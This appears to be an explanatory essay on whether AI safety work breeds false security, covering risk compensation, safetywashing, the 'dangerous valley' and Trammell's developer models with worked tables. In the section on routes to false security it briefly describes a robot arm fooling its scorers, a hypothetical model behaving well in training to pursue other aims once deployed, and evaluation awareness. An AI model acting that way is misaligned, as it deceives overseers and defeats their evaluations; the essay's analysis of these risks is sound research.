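# Whether a false sense of security from safety work increases overall risk

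## The argument and its terms

AI safety work is research, testing, safeguards and published commitments meant to reduce the harm an AI system could do. It can also change how dangerous people think AI is. A false sense of security is a belief that risk has fallen further than it has. For several years, researchers and commentators have worried that some safety work produces one. If people who feel safer take bigger risks with AI, or stop guarding against its dangers, the work could leave the world in more danger than before.

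The argument is that when people see safety work being done, they lower their estimate of the risk by more than the work lowered the risk itself. Those who were held back by fear then relax, and exposure goes up. Exposure is the amount of dangerous activity that takes place, which depends on how many AI systems developers deploy, how capable the systems are and what their owners let them do. If the extra exposure adds more risk than the safety work removed, overall risk rises.

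Each step in the argument can fail. Safety work cannot reassure people who never hear about it, and some of it frightens people, as when a test finds that a model will help with a weapon. Reassurance also makes people less cautious only if fear was restraining them. For example, a developer may already be at its performance boundary, the point beyond which it cannot make its system more capable at reasonable cost, however safe the system is. Reassuring that developer will not make its next model more capable, though the developer may still sell the model to more customers or give it more freedom to act.

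### Who relaxes, and how

Developers make the most direct choices, and to make them they have to judge residual risk, the risk that remains after a safety measure is in place. A developer that underestimates this risk may release a model it would otherwise have held back, or connect the model to tools and accounts it would otherwise have withheld. Several large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and how they will respond to any they find. A developer that overrates a safeguard can more easily conclude that a model has met the policy. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, add that a model might cause a catastrophe before anyone deploys it. Underestimating residual risk could therefore also lead a developer to start or continue a training run when it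 should not.

Regulators relax mostly by not acting. A government that thinks the danger is under control doesn't set up a licensing scheme, or sets one up and lets a doubtful release through. These omissions often have no specific date, so they are hard to find in records.

The public can stop asking for protection. Voters lose interest in new rules, customers drop a boycott, and the researchers and campaigners pressing a company move on. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that people worried about AI catastrophe had been "far too placated" by the existence of safety teams at the big AI companies. The commenter, who shared that worry, wanted the movement to push for a moratorium on development instead. This is one person's impression, with no survey behind it, but it shows that even people who follow the subject closely might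 relax.

### Four effects that people run together

Four different effects can make safety work less useful than it looks, or harmful. Only one of them, false belief, requires someone to be wrong. It occurs when a developer, an official or a voter thinks the risk has fallen by more than it has, and acts on that error. The effect goes away if they learn the truth.

Risk compensation is taking more risk because an activity has become safer or seems safer. Road-safety researchers also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car-safety rules. People compensate even when they judge the risk correctly. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. RLHF makes AI more reliable, so it may be making some companies comfortable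 releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models. Companies could do this even if they estimated every risk correctly. In Trammell's model of a single developer that knows exactly how safe its system is, the added risk can cancel or exceed the safety gain.

Crowding out happens when one safety effort causes others to do less safety work or to drop other protective measures. Trammell calls it crowding out when safety work done outside a company leads the company to do less of its own, and risk compensation when it leads the company to build something more capable. Guest and colleagues warn governments and foundations of the same problem. Companies already have good commercial reasons to make their systems behave as intended, so public money spent on that may pay for work the companies would have done themselves.

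Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for a level of safety high enough for a developer to gain from deployment but too low for society to gain. The valley exists because the developer collects much of the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm if the release goes badly. They treat it as a case of risk compensation, which it is, but the extra risk falls partly on others. When a climber buys a better rope and tries a harder face, the extra risk is mostly the climber's own.

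These effects can occur together, since a developer that overrates its own safeguards may enter the valley without knowing it. But they call for different remedies, because even a good audit does little to restrain a developer that already knows the risk and accepts it. To counter false belief, Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors and clear statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems. They also want developers to keep the ability to withdraw or restrict a model after release, for instance by letting customers use it only through the developer's own servers. For the valley, they recommend licences that let a regulator block a release, and limits on how many actors can deploy dangerous systems.

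Several related arguments that safety work increases risk don't depend on a false sense of security. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment also makes AI easier for malicious people to control, a conclusion that Kirk-Giannini gives reasons to doubt in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. A forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), argues that where no law requires safeguards, cautious companies slow down by adopting the new ones researchers recommend, while reckless companies ignore them and take the lead. This could happen even if everyone involved saw the risk clearly. The post describes the premise that higher safety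 standards slow a company down as perhaps the weakest part of the argument.

### Three routes to false security

Guest and colleagues describe three ways in which alignment work could create the mistaken belief. One is that people think a particular system is aligned when it isn't. Their example is a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it. A more worrying version, which Guest and colleagues described as hypothetical in 2023, is a model that behaves well during training so that it will be deployed and can then pursue other aims. A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its test behaviour unrepresentative. A developer may also wrongly believe that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, and malicious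 users then find a way round them.

People may also judge a current system correctly but wrongly assume that later ones will be as safe. Suppose that a technique makes today's chatbots behave well but will fail on more capable systems. The public concludes that AI is under control and doesn't support the rules that the later systems will need. Guest and colleagues apply this argument to the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, whose misbehaviour made news in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make it less blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues suggest that the failure to do so may have been good for the world, since the episode made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm. This counterfactual judgement depends on how much the awareness was worth, which they don't try to measure.

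The remaining route is safetywashing, which means presenting work as a safety advance when it does little to reduce risk. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice in environmental claims. According to Guest and colleagues, a developer might safetywash to improve its reputation or avoid regulation and boycotts, and work that only looks helpful may be cheaper than work that is. Safetywashing is easier in AI than in many other fields because the same technique often makes a system both safer and more useful, so a company can describe a product improvement as safety without saying anything false. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the research field, which they describe as poorly defined and inconsistently measured. On their account, much safetywashing can happen without any intent to deceive.

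Guest and colleagues mention another possible route in a footnote, and it may be the most common in practice. Safety work deals with some dangers, and people forget the rest. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse advice on using viruses as weapons, while the model still gives advice on using other pathogens this way. CIP's *The AI Safety Paradox* applies the same idea to software built from many AI components, where developers check each component, consider it safe, and miss the risks that arise when the components work together.

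### How the worry developed

The worry developed on sites where people discuss AI risk, mainly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. By 2022 contributors were asking whether safety research might speed up the release of systems that were still dangerous. In July of that year, Scholl (2022) published a short post on LessWrong titled *Safetywashing*. One reply proposed a questionnaire for researchers to include in any paper that claims to reduce existential risk from AI.

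In December 2023, *Safeguarding the safeguards* turned these scattered remarks into a list of four problems, with mechanisms and remedies. The authors ordered the problems roughly by how much harm they expected from each, but say they did not attempt a rigorous ranking. The false sense of security came second, after the danger that alignment work speeds up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards, and before the dangerous valley. They also expected that institutions could manage all four problems well enough for public support for alignment work to remain highly beneficial, so the report is weak evidence that such work should stop.

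*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, June 2026) collects the wider set of objections, from political polarisation to the moral standing of AI systems. It gives the false sense of security one line, which attributes it to misleading or insufficiently useful work. Schmied named the 2023 report as the closest predecessor, and told a reader that all the points had been known in principle for years. He put the chance that AI safety had so far done more good than harm at perhaps 60%, though he held the figure very loosely. This is one person's estimate for the whole field, and it is very little evidence about this particular mechanism.

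### How large the response has to be

A small calculation helps to fix how much has to go wrong. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no measurement. Let

overall risk = risk per use × exposure

and suppose that safety work cuts the risk per use by a fraction *a*, leaving 1 − *a* of what there was. Overall risk then rises only if exposure grows by more than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a halving of the risk (*a* = 0.5) that fraction is 1, so only more than a doubling of exposure undoes the gain. If the cut is 20%, growth of anything over 25% is enough. If it is 90%, exposure has to rise to more than ten times its old level. Feeble safety work is much easier to undo than strong safety work.

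Now add belief. People can't respond to *a*, which nobody observes directly. They respond to *b*, the cut they think has taken place. Let exposure change by a factor of (1 − *b*)^(−*r*), where *r* is the strength of their response. When *r* is 0 they carry on exactly as before. When *r* is 1 they expand just enough to use up the whole of the safety gain they believe in, and think themselves back where they started. Putting the pieces together,

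new overall risk ÷ old overall risk = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)^(−*r*)

which is greater than 1 when *r* exceeds ln(1 − *a*) ÷ ln(1 − *b*).

If people judge the cut correctly, *b* equals *a*, so the two logarithms cancel and *r* must exceed 1 for overall risk to rise. If the true cut is 20% but people believe it is 50%, the threshold drops to about 0.32. The table shows both cases, with overall risk before the safety work set at 100.

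| Strength of response (*r*) | Overall risk when people believe the true figure, 20% | Overall risk when people believe 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 84 | 92 |
| 0.32 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 113 |
| 1 | 100 | 160 |
| 1.5 | 112 | 226 |

At a response of 0.5, well-informed people end up with 11% less risk than they started with, while misinformed people end up with 13% more. At 0.2, even badly misinformed people are still better off than before. A reader commenting on Trammell's post proposed that when the perceived reduction is far larger than the actual one, a project's effects have been negative unless someone corrects the impression. That claim is too strong, because a big misperception does harm only if people act on it strongly enough.

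The effect of exaggeration also depends on how good the safety work is. Pure safetywashing has *a* = 0, so any response raises overall risk. If the true cut is 90% and people think it is 95%, *r* has to pass 0.77 before overall risk rises, which is not far below the threshold when people judge the cut correctly. The threshold is higher when people underrate the work. If everyone thinks a real halving of risk is only a 20% cut, *r* has to exceed 3.1.

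Crowding out affects *a*. If a public programme cuts risk per use by 30%, and developers respond by dropping some of their own precautions, which raises the remaining risk by a seventh, the net cut is 20%. If everyone still credits the programme with a 30% cut, crowding out has also created a false belief. The dangerous valley doesn't appear in the formula, which covers risk but not the benefits of using AI or who gets them. For the same reason, a rise in overall risk doesn't prove that people are worse off, since the benefits that come with it may be worth the added risk.

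The formula is crude in other ways. It treats exposure as a single number, even though adding ten thousand copies of a harmless chatbot is different from adding one system that can run a cyberattack. It also describes the situation after everyone has adjusted, but a legislature takes longer to adjust than a company with a product ready to release. Most importantly, *r* groups together developers, regulators and the public, who were holding back for different reasons and to different degrees. A developer's response depends on how much more it could gain by advancing capabilities and how much it thinks it would lose in a catastrophe.

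## A model of one developer

The formula for overall risk treated *r*, the strength of people's response, as a given. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell derives a single developer's response from what the developer stands to gain and lose, first when its beliefs are accurate and then when they are false.

### The developer's choice

The model has two moves. People outside the developer do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer sees how much they have done and picks *C*, an index of how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it, so *C* covers much of what exposure means. The AI then either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the safe outcome survival and gives it the probability

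P = exp(−*C*/*S*)

Survival is certain when *C* is 0. It becomes less likely as *C* rises, but more slowly if there has been a lot of safety work. A *C* of 0 stands for the highest level of capability that carries no risk, so some AI can exist even when *C* is 0. Trammell explained this after a reader objected that some useful AI threatens nobody's survival.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth *C* + *k*. The constant *k* is the value of life without AI relative to catastrophe, so it is positive if the developer prefers having no AI to suffering a catastrophe. The payoff from survival rises linearly with *C* because Trammell defines one unit of capability as whatever improvement brings the developer one more unit of benefit. That improvement might be a small technical step in one case and an enormous one in another.

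The order of the moves matters because if the developer fixed *C* first and outsiders did their safety work afterwards, the work could only help. Trammell thinks people often picture their own contribution this way, and he finds the same assumption in a formula that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In reality, some of the developer's response comes before the work and some after. Trammell also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so his model excludes crowding out and covers only risk compensation.

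The developer wants to maximise its expected payoff:

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer keeps adding capability while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal. At that point *C* + *k* = *S*, so

*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is no larger than *k*, even the first step isn't worth the risk, and the developer stays at 0. Otherwise, putting this choice of *C* back into the survival formula gives

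P = exp(−1 + *k*/*S*)

This falls as *S* rises whenever *k* is positive. With *k* = 1 the results are as follows.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the developer picks (*C*) | Probability of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 |

When *S* rises from 2 to 4, survival would rise to 0.78 if the developer left capability at 1. But *C* + *k* has to double along with *S*, from 2 to 4. Since *k* doesn't change, the whole increase has to come from *C*, which triples. Risk per unit of capability halves while exposure triples, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.6 in the earlier formula. A developer with a very unsafe technology has little to gain from using it and wants to survive. Safety work increases what the developer can gain, and it then risks its survival to get it.

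If *k* is 0, the developer considers life without AI no better than the catastrophe. It sets *C* equal to *S*, so the survival probability stays at 0.37 however much safety work is done. If *k* is negative, the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. With *k* = −1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 raises the capability it chooses from 3 to 5 and the survival probability from 0.22 to 0.29. Safety work helps here because the developer was already taking so much risk that its capability grows by a smaller proportion than safety does.

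Trammell presumes that *k* is typically positive, but its size is debatable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and concludes that for people now alive even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A developer that reasoned like this would have a low *k*. Wealth may raise *k*, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe how it can make a planner willing to give up more for safety.

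A more cautious developer, with a higher *k*, is safer at any given level of safety work, but additional safety work also backfires more. At *S* = 4, survival is 0.78 if *k* is 3 and 0.47 if *k* is 1. Doubling *S* to 8 lowers survival by 24 percentage points if *k* is 3 and by about 6 if *k* is 1. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) reports a similar result for people whom a safety policy protects from accidents. The more risk-averse they are, the larger their offsetting response is relative to the policy's direct effect.

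The developer in the table isn't making a mistake, because its expected payoff goes up at every step. It values the added capability more than the lost safety. Other people may disagree with that tradeoff. If society gets the same benefit from capability but has a *k* of 10, its expected payoff is 10 when *S* is 1, about 6.7 when *S* is 2 and about 6.1 when *S* is 4. This is the dangerous valley, where the developer goes ahead as soon as *S* passes 1, although society would want no deployment until *S* passed 10.

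### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who divides a budget between carrots and potatoes. To get people to eat more carrots, the government pays for better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy at least as many carrots as before. If she regards the two vegetables as much the same, she switches to carrots and buys fewer potatoes. If she likes a fixed ratio of them in her stew, she spends some of the savings on more potatoes.

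Capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. When *S* doubles, the developer can have twice the capability with the same probability of survival, so each extra unit of capability reduces that probability by half as much as before. Despite its name, safety work therefore acts like the carrot-farming technology. If *k* is 0, the developer's expected payoff is P × *C*, and neither good is worth anything without the other. Economists call these preferences Cobb-Douglas. A shopper who has them buys the same number of potatoes whatever carrots cost, and likewise the developer chooses the same probability of survival whatever *S* is. A positive *k* adds *k* × P to the payoff, which makes survival worth something even with no capability. The two goods are then partial substitutes, and an increase in *S* leads the developer to choose a lower probability of survival in exchange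 for more capability.

How far this applies to other cases depends on the shape of the survival curve. Trammell's condition is that changing *S* has the same effect as rescaling *C*. In reply to a reader, he tried a curve that stays nearly flat at low capability, P = 1 − *C*²/*S*. With *k* = 0, the developer chooses a *C* that keeps survival at two-thirds, again regardless of *S*. With *k* = 1, survival is 0.89 at *S* = 1, 0.80 at *S* = 5 and 0.75 at *S* = 16, so more safety work still lowers survival, though less sharply.

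His other example, P = *S*/(*C* + *S*), is less successful. He claims that all his results hold for it, and it does meet the rescaling condition. But once *S* exceeds *k*, every increase in *C* raises the developer's expected payoff, so there is no optimal level of *C* unless the model also limits capability.

Trammell also argues more generally that the benefit of safety work has to grow, on average, as capability rises from 0, because survival is already certain when *C* is 0 and safety work can only improve it at higher levels. But the benefit can still be concentrated on moderately capable systems. Suppose a new technique raises *S* from 2 to 4 for any system with a *C* of up to 1, and does nothing for more capable ones. A developer that stays at 1 now has an expected payoff of 1.56. A more capable system would bring it less than 1.21, so it stays at 1, and survival rises from 0.61 to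 0.78.

This agrees with a finding about product safety in *A Theoretic Reappraisal of the Offsetting Behavior Hypothesis* (Neill, 1993). Knowing the technology that determines a household's chance of an accident may be enough to be sure that regulation lowers accident rates, without knowing in detail how consumers behave. So whether safety work backfires depends partly on which systems it makes safer.

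### Adding a false belief

The developer may also misjudge *S*. Suppose it starts with *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, judges both correctly and picks a capability of 1, which gives a survival probability of 0.61. Outsiders' safety work then raises *S* to 4. A developer that knew this would pick a capability of 3, and the survival probability would fall to 0.47. But if the work looks more impressive than it is and the developer believes that *S* has reached 8, it picks a capability of 7. It then thinks the survival probability is 0.42, when it is actually exp(−7/4), or 0.17.

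A little under a third of the total fall, the part from 0.61 to 0.47, is correct compensation. The rest, from 0.47 to 0.17, comes from the error, which also lowers the developer's expected payoff at the true odds from 1.89 to 1.39. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to want an honest estimate of its own safety. That reason may be weaker than it sounds, though, because even the deceived developer is better off by its own values than it was before the safety work, when its expected payoff was 1.21.

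When *S* doubles to 4, survival stays at 0.61 only if the developer picks a capability of 2, which means believing that *S* has risen only to 3. Accurate beliefs are therefore not enough for safety work to raise survival in this example. The developer has to underrate the work enough to believe that *S* is below 3.

Trammell shows that a developer's overconfidence can greatly lower survival without changing whether more safety work helps or hurts. Suppose the developer believes *S* is twice its true value, both before and after the new work. It picks *C* = 2*S* − *k*, and survival is exp(−2 + *k*/*S*). With *k* = 1, survival is 0.22 at *S* = 2 and 0.17 at *S* = 4. Survival would be much higher with accurate beliefs, but doubling *S* would still reduce it by about 22%. If *k* were 0, more safety work would still make no difference, and if *k* were negative, it would still help.

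A false sense of security works differently, because the safety work itself creates or enlarges the error. Trammell allows for this by letting the developer believe that the probability of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*^*z*). When *z* is greater than 1, perceived safety grows faster than real safety, and the developer compensates more than it would with accurate beliefs. If *z* is 1.5, for example, the developer is right when *S* is 1, but thinks *S* is 8 when it is 4.

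An error that grows in this way can make useful safety work harmful. With *k* = −1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.22 to 0.29 if beliefs are accurate, but lowers it from 0.15 to 0.11 if *z* is 1.5. So whether a new piece of safety work makes developers more overconfident matters more than whether they are overconfident already. A new technique could do a lot of damage if it convinces a cautious developer that the problem is solved, while a small improvement to a test that everyone already overrates may do little extra damage.

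The reverse error weakens compensation. If outsiders could raise *S* from 2 to 4 without the developer noticing, the developer would leave capability at 1, and survival would rise to 0.78. Trammell mentions secrecy as an extreme case but recognizes that a safety technique usually does nothing until the developer knows about it and uses it.

### When capability reaches a limit

So far the developer could always gain by adding capability. This is Trammell's strongest assumption, and he calls it unrealistic. A real developer has a performance boundary, which is simplest to model by capping *C*.

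Let the cap be 3, with *k* = 1 as before. The developer reaches the cap when *S* is 4, and safety work beyond that point makes the same system safer. At *S* = 10, the developer would pick a capability of 9 without the cap, but the cap keeps it at 3, so survival is exp(−3/10), or 0.74. The table adds a developer that always believes *S* is double its true value.

| Safety work (*S*) | Survival, no cap, accurate belief | Survival, no cap, *S* overrated twofold | Survival, cap of 3, accurate belief | Survival, cap of 3, *S* overrated twofold |
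|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the cap and accurate beliefs, survival first falls and then rises. Trammell expects this to be the usual pattern when *k* is positive, and illustrates it with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying common, which increased the number of crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response.

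The last two columns are the same from *S* = 4 onwards because a developer already at its limit can't respond to good news, true or false. The belief that cut survival from 0.47 to 0.17 without a cap has no effect with one. Below the limit, error is as dangerous as before. At *S* = 2, the overconfident developer goes straight to the cap when it should have stopped at 1, and survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22.

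Survival falls a long way to the bottom of the U, and raising it again takes a lot of safety work. In this example, *S* has to reach 6 before survival returns to the 0.61 it had when *S* was 2, and no amount of safety work brings it back to 1. Someone who starts contributing safety work when *S* is 2 could do harm for some time before doing any good.

Trammell points out that a hard cap makes the change too abrupt, because the developer responds one for one until it reaches the limit and then stops responding. He thinks real developers would always hold back slightly. Close to the most profitable level of capability, a little more benefit takes a very large technical advance, which would add a lot of risk. So compensation should fade as a developer approaches its limit, without quite disappearing.

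The result therefore depends on how far the fear of catastrophe keeps a developer below the level it would choose if safety were no concern. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which he assumes people use less than alcohol mainly because it is so dangerous. If someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people than alcohol does. He expects the same kind of gap to explain much of why racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary drivers, and why competition between developers could strengthen the effect.

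### Whether AI developers fit the model

A commenter on the post doubted that AI developers were showing any "meaningful restraint", meaning holding back a lot from what they could achieve if they weren't worried about safety. If developers never hold back, safety work can't lead them to hold back less, so compensation can't offset its benefits. *Notes on risk compensation* was first published in May 2024 without a caveat about this in its introduction. Trammell then added one, saying it wasn't obvious to him whether compensation was a big deal for AI. He guessed that developers weren't yet holding back much because their systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He thought there was a good chance this would change once developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks.

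This reply is a weaker defence of safety work than it looks, because safety work done while no developer is holding back could still weaken restraint later. The same reader imagined a future year in which every developer is frightened enough to hold back. If researchers have by then spent a decade on how to build things safely, developers will be less frightened and will hold back less. Whether developers have since begun to hold back has to be judged from what they have done.

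The reader also objected that much technical safety work both makes systems safer and helps people reach a shared understanding of how large the risks are and how much each safeguard reduces them. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats this kind of risk evaluation as separate from progress on safety and from restraint on capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) classifies much of AI safety research as risk evaluation, and argues that restraint becomes necessary when evaluation shows that capabilities are advancing faster than safety.

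In this model, correcting a developer's belief about safety can raise survival more than improving safety itself. The developer with no cap that believes *S* is 8 when it is 4 has a survival probability of 0.17. An evaluation that corrects its belief raises that probability to 0.47. If outsiders instead doubled the true *S* to 8 and the developer still overrated it twofold, the probability would fall to 0.15.

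But accurate information raises survival only if the developer was too confident before. If it thought *S* was 2 when *S* was actually 4, it would have kept capability at 1, and survival would have been 0.78. Learning the truth would lead it to raise capability to 3, which would lower survival to 0.47. So the objection holds for research that exposes unexpected dangers, but it is weaker for research that reassures people, even when the reassurance is correct.

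Another commenter objected that the model attributes the disagreement to the developer's preferences, when many people at AI companies want much the same things as safety researchers and differ from them mainly in how dangerous they think AI is. Trammell agreed that differences in belief might matter more, but he expected preferences to differ somewhat too, for example between people who care mostly about the next few decades and people who care about the far future. A proportional disagreement about the size of the risk doesn't change how compensation works, but a disagreement about how much difference additional safety work makes does.

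### Time lags

Trammell thinks that compensation is usually only partial in practice, although his model shows that it can be more than complete. Researchers who measure the effects of safety improvements mostly find some benefit. He gives two reasons to expect this. First, the conditions for full compensation often fail, either because people are close to the limit of what they want to do anyway or, less often, because they value life without the technology no more than the catastrophe. Second, people take time to respond. After *S* rises from 2 to 4, but before the developer has raised its capability from 1 to 3, survival is at 0.78.

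Lags also make compensation harder to detect. A researcher who publishes a safety paper and sees no change in capabilities a month later has learned very little, since the response may take years. Trammell expects partial compensation because of measured benefits, but those measurements could be too high if the studies stopped before people had finished adjusting.

Another post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, is about when to deploy a superintelligent system. Waiting makes the system safer, but it also prolongs people's exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war, from which the system could protect them. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity does best to deploy when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%. An actor that worries about its own survival faces a larger background risk. If that risk is 1% a year,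 it does best for itself by deploying when the deployment risk is about 9%.

The post concludes that spreading a safety technique could increase existential risk if it brings the deployment risk below the selfish actor's threshold but not below humanity's. This is true only if something, such as a new law or a change of mind, would have stopped the actor while it waited for the risk to fall. For example, if the technique cuts the risk from 12% to 5%, the actor deploys at once. Without the technique, and with nothing to stop it, the actor would have waited about three years and then deployed at a higher risk of 9%.

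### Which safety work to prefer

Trammell's advice is for people who want only to maximise the probability of survival, and each point is qualified with "all else equal". He prefers safety measures that developers will take a long time to offset with new capabilities, and work that makes moderately capable systems much safer without doing the same for the most capable ones. Ideally, the work protects the system that the developer was going to deploy anyway but leaves the developer afraid of the one it was holding back. He acknowledges a strong reason to do the opposite. Developers may already be putting plenty of effort into the systems they are about to release, in which case outside work on those systems is more likely to crowd out their own.

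The effect of *k* depends on the type of work. Work that reduces the risk from added capability does less damage where *k* is low. Trammell's example is that *k* may be higher in the United States than in China, because the United States is richer. If the two countries were building very different kinds of AI, developers would compensate less for this sort of work on the Chinese kind. Other work protects moderately capable systems, and mainly reduces how much capability a developer must give up to improve the odds of survival. This work is more valuable where *k* is high, because a developer with more to lose is more willing to make that trade.

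The advice that most directly addresses a false sense of security is to choose work that reduces risk by more than people think. This is awkward for anyone who has to raise money or win an argument by describing how well their work is going. It also conflicts with the aim of giving everyone an accurate picture of the risk, unless people underrate the work without anyone having misled them.

Trammell's remaining suggestions avoid the problem by supplementing or replacing safety work. If a policy raised *S* from 2 to 4 and also capped capability at 1, survival would rise to 0.78. Without the cap, it would fall to 0.47. Where decision-makers underestimate the danger, he suggests telling them about it, for instance through evaluations of their models. He expects that these approaches could also backfire, but for reasons other than risk compensation.

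## Models with competitors and bystanders

The developer in Trammell's model has no competitors and weighs only its own gains and losses. Real developers also put other people at risk, and most would lose the market to rivals if they waited.

### When a release pays only the developer

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion and would be worth $30 billion to society as a whole, including the developer. An accident would cost the developer $50 billion and society $1,000 billion. On average, the developer gains from the release if the probability of an accident is below 10/50, or 20%, but society gains only if it is below 30/1,000, or 3%. The dangerous valley is the range between 3% and 20%, where the developer releases the model against society's interest.

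| Probability of an accident | Developer's expected result from release | Does it release? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 billion | No | 0 |
| 15% | +$2.5 billion | Yes | −$120 billion |
| 5% | +$7.5 billion | Yes | −$20 billion |
| 2% | +$9 billion | Yes | +$10 billion |

Guest and colleagues assume that the developer in this table has a reasonably accurate idea of the risk. At a 15% risk, it still releases the model because it receives a third of the gain and bears a twentieth of the loss.

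Safety work does harm here only when it moves the system from above the valley into it, as a cut from 30% to 15% does. The harm is greatest when the work stops as soon as release becomes profitable. Once the developer has decided to release, more safety work helps, and going from 15% to 5% saves society $100 billion on average. A cut from 30% straight to 2% avoids the valley.

A developer that underestimates the risk will deploy at higher levels of risk. If the true probability is 25% and the developer thinks it is 15%, it releases a model on which it should expect to lose money, even ignoring harm to others, and the expected loss to society is $220 billion.

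### Licences and limits on access

The licences that Guest and colleagues recommend would give a government a say over training and release. They expect the government to decide more in line with society's interest, since it may gain less from the release than the developer and may aim to represent more people. But they also say the valley applies to anyone who influences the decision, including regulators. A government that expects tax revenue or a military advantage from a model may have its own valley. Licensing also depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. In the example, a regulator that refuses any model with a risk above 3% will still approve the one with a 15% risk if safety work has led it to estimate the risk at 2%.

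Another proposal is a Windfall Clause, under which developers would redistribute profits above some very high threshold. If such a clause took half of the developer's $10 billion, the developer would release the model only below 10%, so the valley would shrink from 3–20% to 3–10%. The clause would not affect releases whose profits stay under the threshold.

The remaining proposals limit how many actors can push society into the valley on their own. Governments could license very large computing clusters or restrict exports of AI hardware, and developers could guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. One reckless release is enough, so the risk rises with the number of actors. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of a reckless release, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A thief may be worse than any of these developers, because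 someone who bears none of the loss from an accident gains from deploying the model however likely an accident is. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to computing power may concentrate power in a few hands.

### How rivals spend a safety breakthrough

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, from a 2022 working paper by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, developers are driven by competition rather than by their own desire for capability. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

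The explanation starts from a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve outwards, so a company that kept its performance the same would have a safer system. It could instead accept the old level of risk and build a more capable system. If its rivals do that and it doesn't, it falls behind.

A small example shows how this can cancel the whole gain. Suppose two identical firms compete, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, as in a related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). The winner's system is safe with probability exp(−*p*/*S*), which is Trammell's formula with performance *p* in place of capability. A firm's payoff is zero if it loses the race or causes a disaster.

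When the firms are level, a small increase in *p* raises a firm's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2*p*) and lowers its chance of being safe at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The two effects are equal at *p* = *S*/2, where the winner's system is safe with probability exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, whatever the value of *S*. The table also includes a version in which neither firm can raise performance above 3.

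| Safety work (*S*) | Performance, no boundary | Probability of safety, no boundary | Performance, boundary at 3 | Probability of safety, boundary at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.90 |

The firms give up safety and gain nothing, since each wins half the time whether *S* is 2 or 30. Both would be better off if they agreed to keep performance at 1, but neither can hold its own performance there alone, because its rival would then win more often.

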